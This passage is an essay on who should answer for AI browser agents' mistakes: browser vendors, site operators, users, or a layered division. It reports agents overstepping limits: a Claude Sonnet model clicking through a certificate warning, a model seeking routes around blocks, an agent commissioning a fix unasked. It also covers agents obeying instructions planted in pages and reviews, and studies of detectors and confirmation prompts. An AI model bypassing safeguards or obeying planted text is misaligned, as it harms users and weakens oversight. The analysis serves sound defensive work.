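Browsers had other safeguards before agents arrived, and some disappeared when companies rebuilt browsers around a model. Ukani and colleagues sent eight agents to a safe test page on Google's list of phishing and malware sites. Six displayed no warning. The other two, both from Anthropic, displayed the warning built into the ordinary browser they ran on. Browserbase's Director was running a version of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, that was 16 major releases out of date. Browserbase had updated it by November 2025.

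Vendors disagreed about whether the missing warnings were theirs to fix. Perplexity had fixed Comet by early December 2025, and Amazon paid the researchers a bounty for their report on its agent. Google rated the issue second-highest priority. OpenAI and the makers of Director dismissed it.

In another test, the open-source agent Browser Use reached a site with a security certificate that no recognised authority had issued. The browser displayed its usual warning, and the Claude Sonnet model operating the browser clicked through it to finish the task. Browser vendors designed such warnings for people, and a confirmation prompt is not a safeguard if the model can answer it itself. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore propose that browsers reserve certain sensitive actions for real users, through an interface that the agent can't operate.

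Vendors are also building detectors for malicious pages. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed with Perplexity, so the figures are a vendor's own. The researchers generated 14,719 web pages modelled on material from a browser agent with millions of users. Some pages contained planted instructions, and others contained harmless text that resembled them. The researchers trained the detector on three quarters of the pages and tested it on the rest. It caught 84.1% of the attacks, and 97.8% of its alarms were correct. It took less than a second per page. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model, took 23 to 36 seconds on the same task and was somewhat less accurate overall.

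Speed matters because the agent has to wait for a slow check or act before it finishes. But the detector missed about one attack in six even on pages similar to its training data. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.90 to 0.79 when attackers hid instructions in parts of the page it had not trained on. The detector also ignores images. Making it more sensitive would catch more attacks but interrupt more harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues set it to raise a false alarm on about 1% of harmless pages. If those errors were independent, an agent that read 50 harmless pages would have about a 40% chance of at least one needless interruption.

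### Agents outside the browser, and the cost of strict gates

A gate in the browser can stop only what passes through the browser. Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that Ukani and colleagues tested, controls a whole desktop and could delete a folder without loading a web page. Agents can also send email or place orders by connecting directly to a service. Chrome partly accounts for this in its own agent by separating the tools that read data from the tools that change it and checking whether each use suits the task, but these measures don't cover an agent running on another company's server.

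OpenAI's move from Atlas to a desktop app and a Chrome extension makes the boundary harder to draw. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, saw the move as a change of strategy rather than a retreat from browsers. Supporters of browser responsibility can reply that the duty should fall on whoever writes the software that carries out the model's proposals, whether that is a browser, an extension or a desktop app, because they can hold those proposals. This reply works for confirmations but less well for origin rules, which depend on a page having an address that the browser can check. Files on a desktop have no such addresses.

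Strict gates also make agentic browsers less convenient. Trail of Bits suggests running the agent in a separate browser with none of the user's logins. This would protect the user's accounts, but the firm admits it would also remove much of what makes agentic browsers attractive. Signing in again for each task restores some of the usefulness but takes extra effort. If confirmations are frequent, users may start approving them without reading them.

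A vendor that accepts these drawbacks can lose customers to one that doesn't. Firefox was the least risky browser in the Washington tests and also the most limited. Roesner said that companies are releasing agentic browsers "because they're under competitive pressure". Someone who tires of Chrome's questions can switch to another browser, or stay in Chrome and install an extension that asks fewer. Employers can restrict extensions through Chrome's business controls, but private users choose their own.

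Competition gives vendors the most reason to relax gates that interrupt a task the user really wanted done, such as a confirmation before each purchase. They have less reason to drop origin labels, which slow BrowserOS only a little, or phishing warnings, which few customers would leave a browser over. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call for standards across agentic browsers. A common rule on which actions need a human click would keep a vendor from winning customers by leaving that click out, if the rule also applied to the makers of extensions and desktop agents.

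## The case for letting site operators decide

A check on a site's own server covers every order an agent places there. A user who tires of Chrome's confirmation prompts can switch to another browser, but an order for dog food still reaches the pet shop's server, whether it comes from a browser, an extension, a desktop app or an agent that never opens a web page. The user can avoid the shop's check only by going to a different shop.

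The order also takes effect on that server, where the operator has information that the model and the browser lack. The pet shop knows that this customer has bought one bag a month for two years and that the delivery address changed four minutes ago. A file-storage service knows whether it can restore a deleted folder.

Operators also often bear part of the cost of an agent's mistakes. If an agent orders ten bags instead of one, the shop answers the complaint, takes back nine bags and may lose money on a disputed card payment. The shop therefore has a reason to weigh preventing mistaken orders against annoying other customers with extra checks, whereas the model developer may never learn of the mistake.

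### A right to exclude and a duty to check

"Sites should decide" can mean that site operators have a right to exclude or limit agents, or that they have a duty to check what agents do. The basis for the right is that operators control their own servers and bear the costs that agents impose there. The basis for the duty is that operators can hold or reverse an action that would hurt someone else. An operator can have either one without the other. For example, a bank might have to admit any agent its customer chooses and still have to check large transfers, while a shop might be free to turn away every agent and owe no special care to the ones it admits.

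Amazon claims the right to restrict agents but disclaims most of the responsibility for what they do. Its *Conditions of Use* (2025) let the company restrict any agent at its sole discretion, but they also make customers "accept responsibility for all activities that occur under your account" and state that customers use Amazon's services at their own risk. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over purchases made through the Comet browser concerns the right to exclude agents.

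### Amazon's terms for shoppers' and sellers' agents

The Agent Terms, a section of those Conditions, define an agent as any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or organisation. They apply to anyone who uses, allows or enables an agent, so they cover both Perplexity and a customer who sends Comet to buy dog food. The printed version dates from May 2025, but ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026), an archive of the company's terms, shows the main clause still in place in September 2026.

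Under the first clause, an agent must identify itself at all times and must stay away if Amazon has asked it to. The second lets Amazon limit whether and how any agent uses its services, including by technical measures, so an agent that obeys every other rule may still be refused access.

The third clause says that an agent must give its name in the user-agent string, the line in every web request that identifies the software sending it. This is easy for an agent that runs in its own browser. It is harder in the user's Chrome, where the same browser sends both the person's requests and the agent's, and would have to add the name only to the agent's. A dishonest sender can also falsify the string.

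The agent may not disguise itself by imitating the speed or pattern of human typing and navigation, or by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to keep software out. It must truthfully answer any question on a page about whether it is a human or a computer. It also may not get around any measure meant to block or limit agents. A model that looks for another route when blocked, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's tests, could break this last rule without its user knowing.

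These clauses control an agent's access but don't cover what it buys. An agent that identifies itself and doesn't bypass CAPTCHAs complies with all of them even if it orders ten bags of dog food instead of one. The terms would also give Amazon the information it needs to treat an agent's order more cautiously than a person's.

Businesses that sell through Amazon also use agents, and one error can put a wrong price on a whole catalogue. A separate Agent Policy has covered these agents since 4 March 2026. According to Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, agents must identify themselves as automated systems, comply with the policy at all times and cease access if Amazon requests it. Sellers got two weeks' notice. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Have 2 Weeks to Ensure Compliance of Tools They Use* (2026) passed on a sellers' law blog's advice to build a "kill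 switch" into automated tools before the deadline. Such a switch could stop a faulty pricing program, but only after somebody notices the problem.

Sellers were unsure which software the policy covered, because the announcement used the phrase "automated software or AI agents". One asked about a program that fetches pending orders and returns tracking numbers, and another about a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon. PPC Land (2026) found no official answer to the reimbursement question, and no threshold at which ordinary software becomes an agent.

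Amazon expects the makers of these tools to make sure the tools act correctly. In August 2026 it revised its agreement with them, and it described the change as clarifying that actions performed for customers "are accurate, complete, and policy-compliant". A month later it let sellers run their Amazon businesses from Anthropic's Claude through a plugin (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents*). So Amazon allows outside agents, at least through access it has built for them.

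### How other operators' rules compare

eBay's rules come closer to regulating the purchase itself. Its User Agreement already prohibited robots and other automated tools without permission. In February 2026 eBay added "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders "without human review", as the old and new wordings in Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* show. Human review does not clearly make an agent acceptable, because the clause lists bots driven by language models separately. An agent that stops to let its user approve the basket may still need eBay's permission.

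eBay had put similar wording in its robots.txt file two months earlier, as Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) reported. Robots.txt is a text file in which a site tells automated visitors, such as search engines' crawlers, which pages to leave alone. Shopify, whose software runs many small online shops, had added a comparable rule to those shops' files in 2025, against completing a payment without a final review step.

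The robots.txt file suits crawlers better than agents. Its standard commands allow or disallow parts of a site for a named visitor, but no command lets an agent fill a basket while forbidding it to pay. eBay therefore had to state its policy as an English sentence, which ordinary crawler software doesn't interpret. The file also can't enforce its rules, and an agent clicking through a user's browser may never open it. eBay also used the standard commands to block companies by name, including Perplexity and Anthropic, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*. CX Network reported that eBay blocked all automated agents except Google's shopping bot from the part of the site that handles shopping carts. eBay told CX Network that its rules keep interactions "predictable and safe" and let it apply safeguards and usage limits.

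Walmart chose to admit agents on conditions. In October, its *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced terms for agents, a direct connection called the Agent Gateway, and Agent Profiles, which the company planned to launch within a month. Rijo (2026) explains in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* that an agent today signs in as the customer, and its purchases are mixed with the customer's own in the order history. A profile gives the agent a separate identity inside the account, so the customer can see the agent's orders separately and switch it off at any time.

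Walmart's terms also cover agents' conduct, which Amazon's Agent Terms do not. Agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends", may not change the payment method, and may see only the information a task requires (Sunil, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*). For example, Walmart will help an agent find the sourdough bread a customer usually buys without sharing the rest of their shopping history. The customer approves every purchase unless they have given the agent a budget. Walmart says it will block agents that break the rules.

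The home-improvement chain Home Depot has a simpler condition. It will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for, according to its chief information officer, Angie Brown (PYMNTS, *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers*, 2026). Home Depot was discussing with Meta how Meta's AI assistant, Muse, should do this. Knowing who the customer is lets a shop check an order against that person's history and contact them if something looks wrong.

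Banks have the most to lose from a mistaken transfer, and some appear to be strict about agents as a result. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab block unauthorised outside agents from moving customers' money, according to *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small AI news site. They may still allow agents they have approved to do so.

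### Gates on the operator's own server

Most of the gates a site can build predate AI agents. Like a browser's fixed rules, they are ordinary program code, so a planted instruction can't change how they behave.

Site operators can require a second login step before sensitive changes. A pet shop's server, for example, might accept a repeat order to the usual address on the strength of the login cookie, but ask for fresh proof of identity before it changes the address. This would fill the gap that the browser defence SOPGuard leaves for attacks within a single site, because the change would wait until the customer responded. The strength of this protection depends on the kind of proof, though. If the shop emails a code and the agent can read the user's inbox, the agent can complete the step alone. A passkey that requires the user's fingerprint is much harder for the agent to supply.

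The server can also enforce a spending limit by adding up what an agent has spent and refusing any purchase that would exceed the limit. Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples but, as Rijo points out, doesn't say whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. The period matters because an agent limited to $100 per order could spend $1,000 in ten orders. A spending limit also doesn't stop an inexpensive mistake, such as buying the wrong food for a dog with an allergy. Mastercard's testing guide for merchants suggests a more precise check, in which the shop's system records what the buyer intends to purchase and rejects requests that fall outside the constraints attached to it. If the recorded intention was to buy one bag, the server could refuse an order for ten at any price.

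With a holding period, the site accepts an action but delays its effect. The shop could tell the customer about a new delivery address and wait a day before sending goods there. With an undo window, the action takes effect at once but stays reversible for a while, as when a storage service keeps deleted files in a bin for 30 days. The undo window inconveniences people less and is usually the better choice where it works, but it can't recall a message that someone has read or money that a thief has withdrawn. Both gates also rely on the user noticing the problem in time, so the site should notify the user directly and not rely on the agent's report.

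A site can apply all of these checks, except the agent's own spending limit, without knowing whether a person or an agent clicked, but then people who shop for themselves face the same delays. Sites can avoid this by giving agents separate permissions. The customer gives the agent its own credential, and the server attaches a shorter list of rights to it, such as searching, filling a basket and repeating an old order. The server rejects any request to change the address with that credential, whatever led the model to make it. But an agent that holds the customer's cookie can ignore its own credential and act as the customer, so the site has to detect such agents or rely on their developers to make them use the credential.

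### Declaring permitted actions with VOIX and WebMCP

Server permissions don't help an agent work out what an ambiguous button such as "Buy again" will do. VOIX and WebMCP are proposals for sites to declare their actions in a form agents can read.

Schultze and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt presented VOIX in *Building the Web for Agents* (2025). It adds two elements to HTML, the language in which developers write web pages. One declares a tool, which is an action the agent may request, and the other gives context, which is information about the current state of the page. The pet shop might write:

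```html
<tool name="reorder"
      description="Put a past order in the basket. Does not pay.">
  <prop name="order_id" type="string" required></prop>
</tool>

<context name="basket">
  Empty. Delivery to the customer's saved home address.
</context>
```

An agent that supports VOIX would call "reorder" with the number of last month's order, and the shop's code would fill the basket. The shop has declared no tool for paying or changing the address, so an agent that keeps to the declared tools leaves both to the customer. The shop receives the order number but not the user's conversation with the agent. Schultze and colleagues tested VOIX in a three-day hackathon, in which 16 developers used it to build working applications. This is evidence that developers can learn VOIX quickly, but the trial didn't measure whether VOIX prevents harmful actions.

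Engineers from Google and Microsoft have developed WebMCP in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium. It works mainly through a page's code, which registers each tool with the browser by giving its name, a description, the inputs it needs and the function to run. The browser gives the agent the list of tools and runs a tool's function when the agent calls it. Because the call passes through the browser, the vendor can ask the user to confirm it first. Registering tools could also help with one of Chrome's weaker points, since the browser would no longer have to infer from a button's label whether a click is a purchase.

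Agents using Walmart's Agent Gateway bypass the web page and connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems directly to outside services. The browser therefore has no clicks to pause, so the agent's harness and Walmart's own approval step have to do the checks.

A declaration limits only agents that follow it. If the pet shop's page still has an ordinary button for changing the address, an agent can click that instead, so the shop has to enforce the same limits on its server. The browser also can't be sure a declaration is true. A dishonest shop could describe a function as filling the basket when it places the order.

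### Rival agents, small shops and dishonest sites

An operator with the right to exclude agents for safety can use it to exclude competitors. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency when it blocked Muse in September 2026. But according to PPC Land, Amazon took in $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and advertisements are of little use to an agent sent to find the cheapest dog food. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which it credits with $12 billion in additional sales in 2025. Another Amazon feature, Buy for Me, buys from other companies' sites on a customer's behalf, and eBay's new clause appears to cover it.

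Amazon replies that Muse did not identify itself and that Meta had no permission to send it. Sunil adds that Amazon had first asked Meta to exclude its site from the service. This is a good reason to block a disguised agent, because a shop can't apply tighter limits to an agent it can't recognize. It is a much weaker reason to block an agent that identifies itself and waits for approval before paying, but Amazon's terms allow it to block both. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

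Walmart's plan makes it harder to argue that safety requires excluding agents, but Walmart had not put the plan into practice when it announced it, and it has commercial reasons to welcome agents that its largest rival turns away. A safety rule would set out how an agent must behave and admit any agent that complied, whereas eBay blocks named companies. Excluding agents that identify themselves may reduce safety by giving their makers a reason to hide them.

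Operators can also reply that customers are free to shop elsewhere. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some online retailers accept agents while others block them. This is a fair answer for dog food but less convincing for a bank account, which takes effort to move. It also assumes that enough shops will let agents in. In June a panel of industry speakers agreed that shops weren't ready. Retailers' policies, security protocols and missing standards made it hard for customers to get an agent to complete a purchase, according to Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. But no one is ready* (2026).

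A duty to check agents would cost small operators more than they could easily afford. Unlike Amazon, a small pet shop may not have a programmer who could build a system for detecting agents. PYMNTS cites a survey in which only 15% of merchants had product data ready for agents to read. The figure doesn't measure security, but a shop that hasn't prepared its product data for agents probably hasn't written separate permissions for them either.

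The usual answer is that small shops rent their software, and a platform such as Shopify can add a gate to all of its shops at once. Payment firms can supply other gates. According to Cross, the payments processor FIS has called for virtual cards for agents with built-in spending limits and lists of permitted merchants. These cards would require little or no work from the shop, but the card's issuer would control the gate and may not know what is in the basket. A duty on site operators would therefore have to cover platforms as well as shops, and be stricter for a bank than for a small shop.

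Safety duties on site operators don't protect a user from a site built to cheat them. A fake pet shop won't ask for a second login before taking the money, and it may have planted the instruction that brought the agent there. The user then depends on the model's resistance to manipulation, the browser's warnings and the bank. Defenders of site control can accept this, since their argument concerns honest operators, but it means site control can't be the only protection.

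Honest operators also publish material that can mislead an agent, including their customers' reviews. Amazon reserves the right "(but not the obligation)" to remove such content, and its terms say that it "does not regularly review posted content". Amazon may do more in practice than its terms promise. If a duty to check agents' actions also covered the text that prompts those actions, operators would have to look for planted instructions as they already look for spam. A model developer or browser vendor can design its own product to ignore a malicious review, but the operator can delete the review before more agents read it.

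## The case for holding users and deploying organisations responsible

The user decides what to ask an agent for, so the user can tell whether an order for ten bags of dog food is a mistake. The model developer and browser vendor can't, and neither can the pet shop, even if it deletes every malicious review. Users also choose which agent to run, which accounts it can reach and whether it may use a stored card, and they benefit when the task goes well. On this view, they should answer for the order as if they had placed it themselves.

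At work, the deploying organisation makes most of the choices about what an agent can access. For example, it decides whether the agent can open the folder with the only copy of its accounts, and it knows that no other copy exists. This partly answers the objection that a model acts on incomplete information, since the organisation can keep the agent away from anything the model might misjudge.

The view also protects the user's freedom to choose software. If an agent is the user's tool, as a browser is, a shop has little more say over it than over the customer's brand of phone. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, has held that it is the user who accesses a site through an agent. If Amazon were responsible for everything an outside agent did, it would have more reason to block Meta's agent. A user who accepts the risk can run any agent, including an open-source one with no company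 behind it.

However, most tools don't decide how to do the job. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action.

### What the terms of service require

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for its autonomous agents, which it calls dots. The clause, which ConductAtlas says was added in September 2026, holds users "responsible for actions [dots] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also set appropriate limits, review what the agents do, monitor their own accounts and promptly report payment errors to the bank or payment provider. A separate clause makes users "solely responsible" for what they do through apps that connect ChatGPT to other services, such as requesting a table on a restaurant's website.

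Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions", a term that covers anything Claude does on their behalf. Users acknowledge that these actions may not work as intended and agree not to rely on them without checking. As far as the law allows, Anthropic limits its liability to a user to $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever is greater. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses and legal costs from claims over their use of the service. Google similarly makes users responsible for Gemini's actions during an auto browse task.

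Loyal Agents, a project on the duties AI agents should owe their users, surveyed the terms of four consumer AI products and found that all four left risk with the user without defining the relationship. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. The project proposes that companies instead accept defined duties, such as loyalty, care and asking for confirmation.

Anthropic's clauses mostly determine who is responsible for the outcome, while OpenAI's also assign the user a task. The product's controls limit how well the user can do it.

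### What administrators can switch off

Employers have much stronger controls than private users. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes the controls in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. An administrator first decides which outside services the agent may connect to, and each employee then authorises their own account. The administrator can also remove single actions, so that the agent can draft an email but not send it, or search files but not delete them. Removing an action works better than prompting the agent not to take it, because a planted instruction cannot make the agent call a tool it doesn't have.

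Administrators can also restrict which internet addresses Cowork's remote sessions may contact, so a hijacked agent has nowhere to send stolen data. A single switch disconnects every outside service for all employees, even mid-task. In OpenAI's business products, administrators can suspend an employee's access, and a company can control which apps its workspace allows.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, tested the principle on an agent that helps the company's engineers respond to technical failures. It could read logs, post in the company's chat and draft documents. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it to a newer Claude model and changed nothing else. During one incident the agent found the cause before the engineer on call arrived and, without being told to, asked another agent to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it took effect. The restrictions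 held even though nobody had foreseen the behaviour, which is why Clinton advises companies to limit access instead of relying on what they believe a model can do. But the change in model caused the new behaviour, and a deployer that uses another company's model has little say in how that model changes.

Browser agents are harder to restrict in this way. Clinton warns that an agent without a delete tool could still use an engineer's browser to delete the same resource. To prevent this, the company would have to block the site or reduce the engineer's own rights on it.

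Clinton holds that when employees run an agent under their own login, "the person at the keyboard is accountable for the outcome". He concedes that accountability becomes ambiguous once the agent uses that login in systems the person isn't watching. A private user has no administrator to remove the delete button. Claude's apps let users allow, block or require approval for each kind of action, but much of the protection depends on the confirmation prompt.

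### Whether people read confirmation prompts

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Claude Code is a programming agent that, by default at the time, asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic attributes a loss of attention to "approval fatigue", but the figure measures only how often users clicked "approve". Someone who read every prompt carefully could also accept 93% of them if most of the requests were harmless. NHIMG, a site about digital identity security, reported that users approved the prompts "without reading", but Anthropic had not measured whether users read them.

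By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also reported an experiment that gives better evidence of how much attention users pay to prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

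Anthropic published this experiment while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped. It called the feature arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

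Some prompts are hard to judge even for users who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, means approving whatever code that file contains.

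Some permission prompts, such as one about buying dog food, are easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested everyday prompts like this on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. The tasks required eleven of these, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

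People who saw every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 54% for those who had the model's help and 40% for those who had written their own rules. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control. Not every approval was a lapse, since most people were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight. But about a third of those who saw every action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

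Participants in Yan's simulation did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw plain descriptions and only 18 prompts. The group with the most prompts also blocked the most, so prompting users often does not seem to do much harm over a short day. The simulation involved no real money or data.

Users of browser agents can also miss errors that no prompt points out. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, a browser agent that lets users edit its plan and asks before irreversible actions. Ten of the 12 completed attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. In another task, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket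 held two. The researchers then designed a clearer display, and another 12 participants found errors faster with it. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

### How many prompts a day would bring

The number of confirmation prompts depends on the policy. Suppose a user gives an agent five jobs in a day. Under a strict policy, the agent asks before every step that enters or changes something. Under a loose policy, it asks before the final step of a task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before adding items to a basket. The loose policy comes from an instruction for browser agents reprinted in *Morae* (2025), a paper on agents that pause for the user's choices. The counts below are assumptions about how many steps an ordinary site would need.

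| Job | Prompts under the strict policy | Prompts under the loose policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder dog food | 4 (basket, address, card, order) | 1 |
| Answer five emails | 10 (write and send each) | 5 |
| Book a vet's appointment | 4 (service, time, details, booking) | 1 |
| Compare train fares on three sites | 9 (route, date and search on each) | 0 |
| Delete 12 old files | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 39 | 8 |

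Participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, the strict policy would take just over five minutes a day and the loose one about a minute. Five minutes is not much, but it would be split across 39 interruptions, nine of them about train searches. A user who delegated slightly more in one sitting would get more than 50 prompts, and by the 50th, Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in twenty.

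The loose policy interrupts the user less often, but the user has to catch more at each prompt. If a planted instruction changes the delivery address, an agent under the strict policy asks the user about the address directly. Under the loose policy, the agent may treat the change as an intermediate step, and the user will notice only if the final prompt displays the new address. Similarly, the single prompt for 12 files helps only if the user reads the whole list.

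### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that it is often too quick to blame the user who approved a harmful action. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person in a complex automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened.

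One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in one crucial tank, so operators had to infer it from another reading, which was wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

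Elish also draws on the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with an emergency they did not understand. People are bad at taking over at the last minute, and they pay less attention as automation does more of the work. Passi and Singh apply the argument to AI agents, criticising OpenAI for assuring users in 2025 that "you're always in control" because they could interrupt the agent at any time. A pause button helps only users who know what the agent has done and when to press it. Passi and Singh add that a more reliable agent can be harder to supervise, because users become complacent.

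Defenders of user responsibility can reply that nobody forces a shopper to use an agent, whereas an airline's pilots have to fly the aircraft they are given. Elish also writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and she accepts that some automated systems create no crumple zone. For example, after the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators blamed the manufacturer's software rather than the technicians.

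How far the argument excuses an agent's user depends on what the user could see. It applies to someone whose agent obeyed a hidden instruction in a review and then displayed only the prompt "Place order?", but not to someone whose agent emptied a folder as instructed. An employee may be in a worse position than either if the employer chose the agent and set a pace that leaves no time for checking. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers assign people to oversight only if they also give them the time, training and authority to do it.

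### Plans, irreversible steps and preset limits

One reply is to ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user can edit the plan before the agent carries it out. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people give plans more thought, though a programmer may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they did some of their supervision in advance, by setting limits and planning with the agent.

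*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising a browser agent with 48 people on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often when supervision centred on a plan, but users with a plan were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Because a plan is a forecast, it also can't reveal an instruction hidden in a page.

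Another reply is to prompt users only before steps that are hard to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation before steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope, with separate rules for payments, deletions and messages. For reversible steps, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel. Both ideas would remove most of the 39 prompts in the strict policy, but they depend on software to recognise which steps matter, as Chrome's confirmations do.

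Anthropic has handed most approvals to its auto mode classifier, which tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. In Claude Code, the user gets the decision back after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. On the company's own figures, this should make users safer, but it also weakens the argument for holding them responsible, because Anthropic's software now makes decisions that users used to make. The consumer terms of October 2025 have no exception for harmful actions that the classifier lets through.

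Preset limits leave the decision to users but let them make it at a calmer moment. However, people avoid making it. In Yan's study, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under those rules. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two unrequested actions without interfering with any task, yet only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Yan's categories were broad, and users might find it easier to commit to a narrower rule, such as a ban on new delivery addresses.

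Users can also remove limits that get in their way. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. An employer can lock its settings so that staff can't loosen them mid-task, but a private user who sets a spending limit in the agent's own settings can usually raise it when it blocks a purchase.

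## The case for dividing responsibility by layer

Supporters of dividing responsibility by layer argue that no party sees or controls everything, so each should answer for the layer it does control. For example, if a private user raises an agent's spending limit, a bad order can still be prevented if the browser asks before paying or the shop holds unusual purchases. Supporters want the browser vendor to be responsible for the first protection and the shop for the second.

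The developer, the browser vendor, the site operator and the user each know something the others don't, so each of the other four positions leaves a gap that another party could close. A party that carried the whole duty would be responsible for things it could neither see nor change, and the others would have less reason to act on what they know.

Dividing the work also lets each party build the checks that are easiest for it to build. A shop that already sends login codes can require one before an address change. A model developer would have to train its model to act carefully on every shop's account page, and the model might still make mistakes.

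Cyber security agencies favour layered defences because any component may fail. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six agencies from five countries, advises against relying on a single security mechanism. The agencies add that risks often come from interactions between components, so a company that examines only its own component may miss them.

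### The cloud computing precedent

Cloud computing poses a similar problem, since neither the provider nor the customer controls the whole system. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses a "shared responsibility model", in which AWS handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. If a business rents a virtual server, AWS protects the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers' systems separate. The customer updates the server's operating system, sets the firewall and decides who may log in. If the business rents a finished service such as file storage, AWS also maintains the operating system, but the customer is still responsible for its data and for deciding who can open it.

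In 2019 an intruder took the data of about 100 million Americans from Capital One, a bank that kept it on Amazon's cloud. The intruder got in through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured. A US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million. Two US senators thought Amazon's design shared the blame, and Amazon later added a protection against the method used. The written division of responsibility between Amazon and its customers made clear that the firewall was the bank's duty, but it didn't prevent the theft or prove that the duties were divided correctly.

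The comparison between cloud services and agents fails for websites because a cloud provider has a contract with its customer, whereas an agent often acts on the site of a company that has no contract with the agent's developer. When Comet places an order at the pet shop, Perplexity and the shop each have terms with the user but may have none with each other. Staufer and colleagues note that sites may have no relationship with an agent's developer and no mechanism for negotiating or verifying terms. A site can publish rules for all visiting agents, as Amazon does, but it then sets the duties of both sides by itself.

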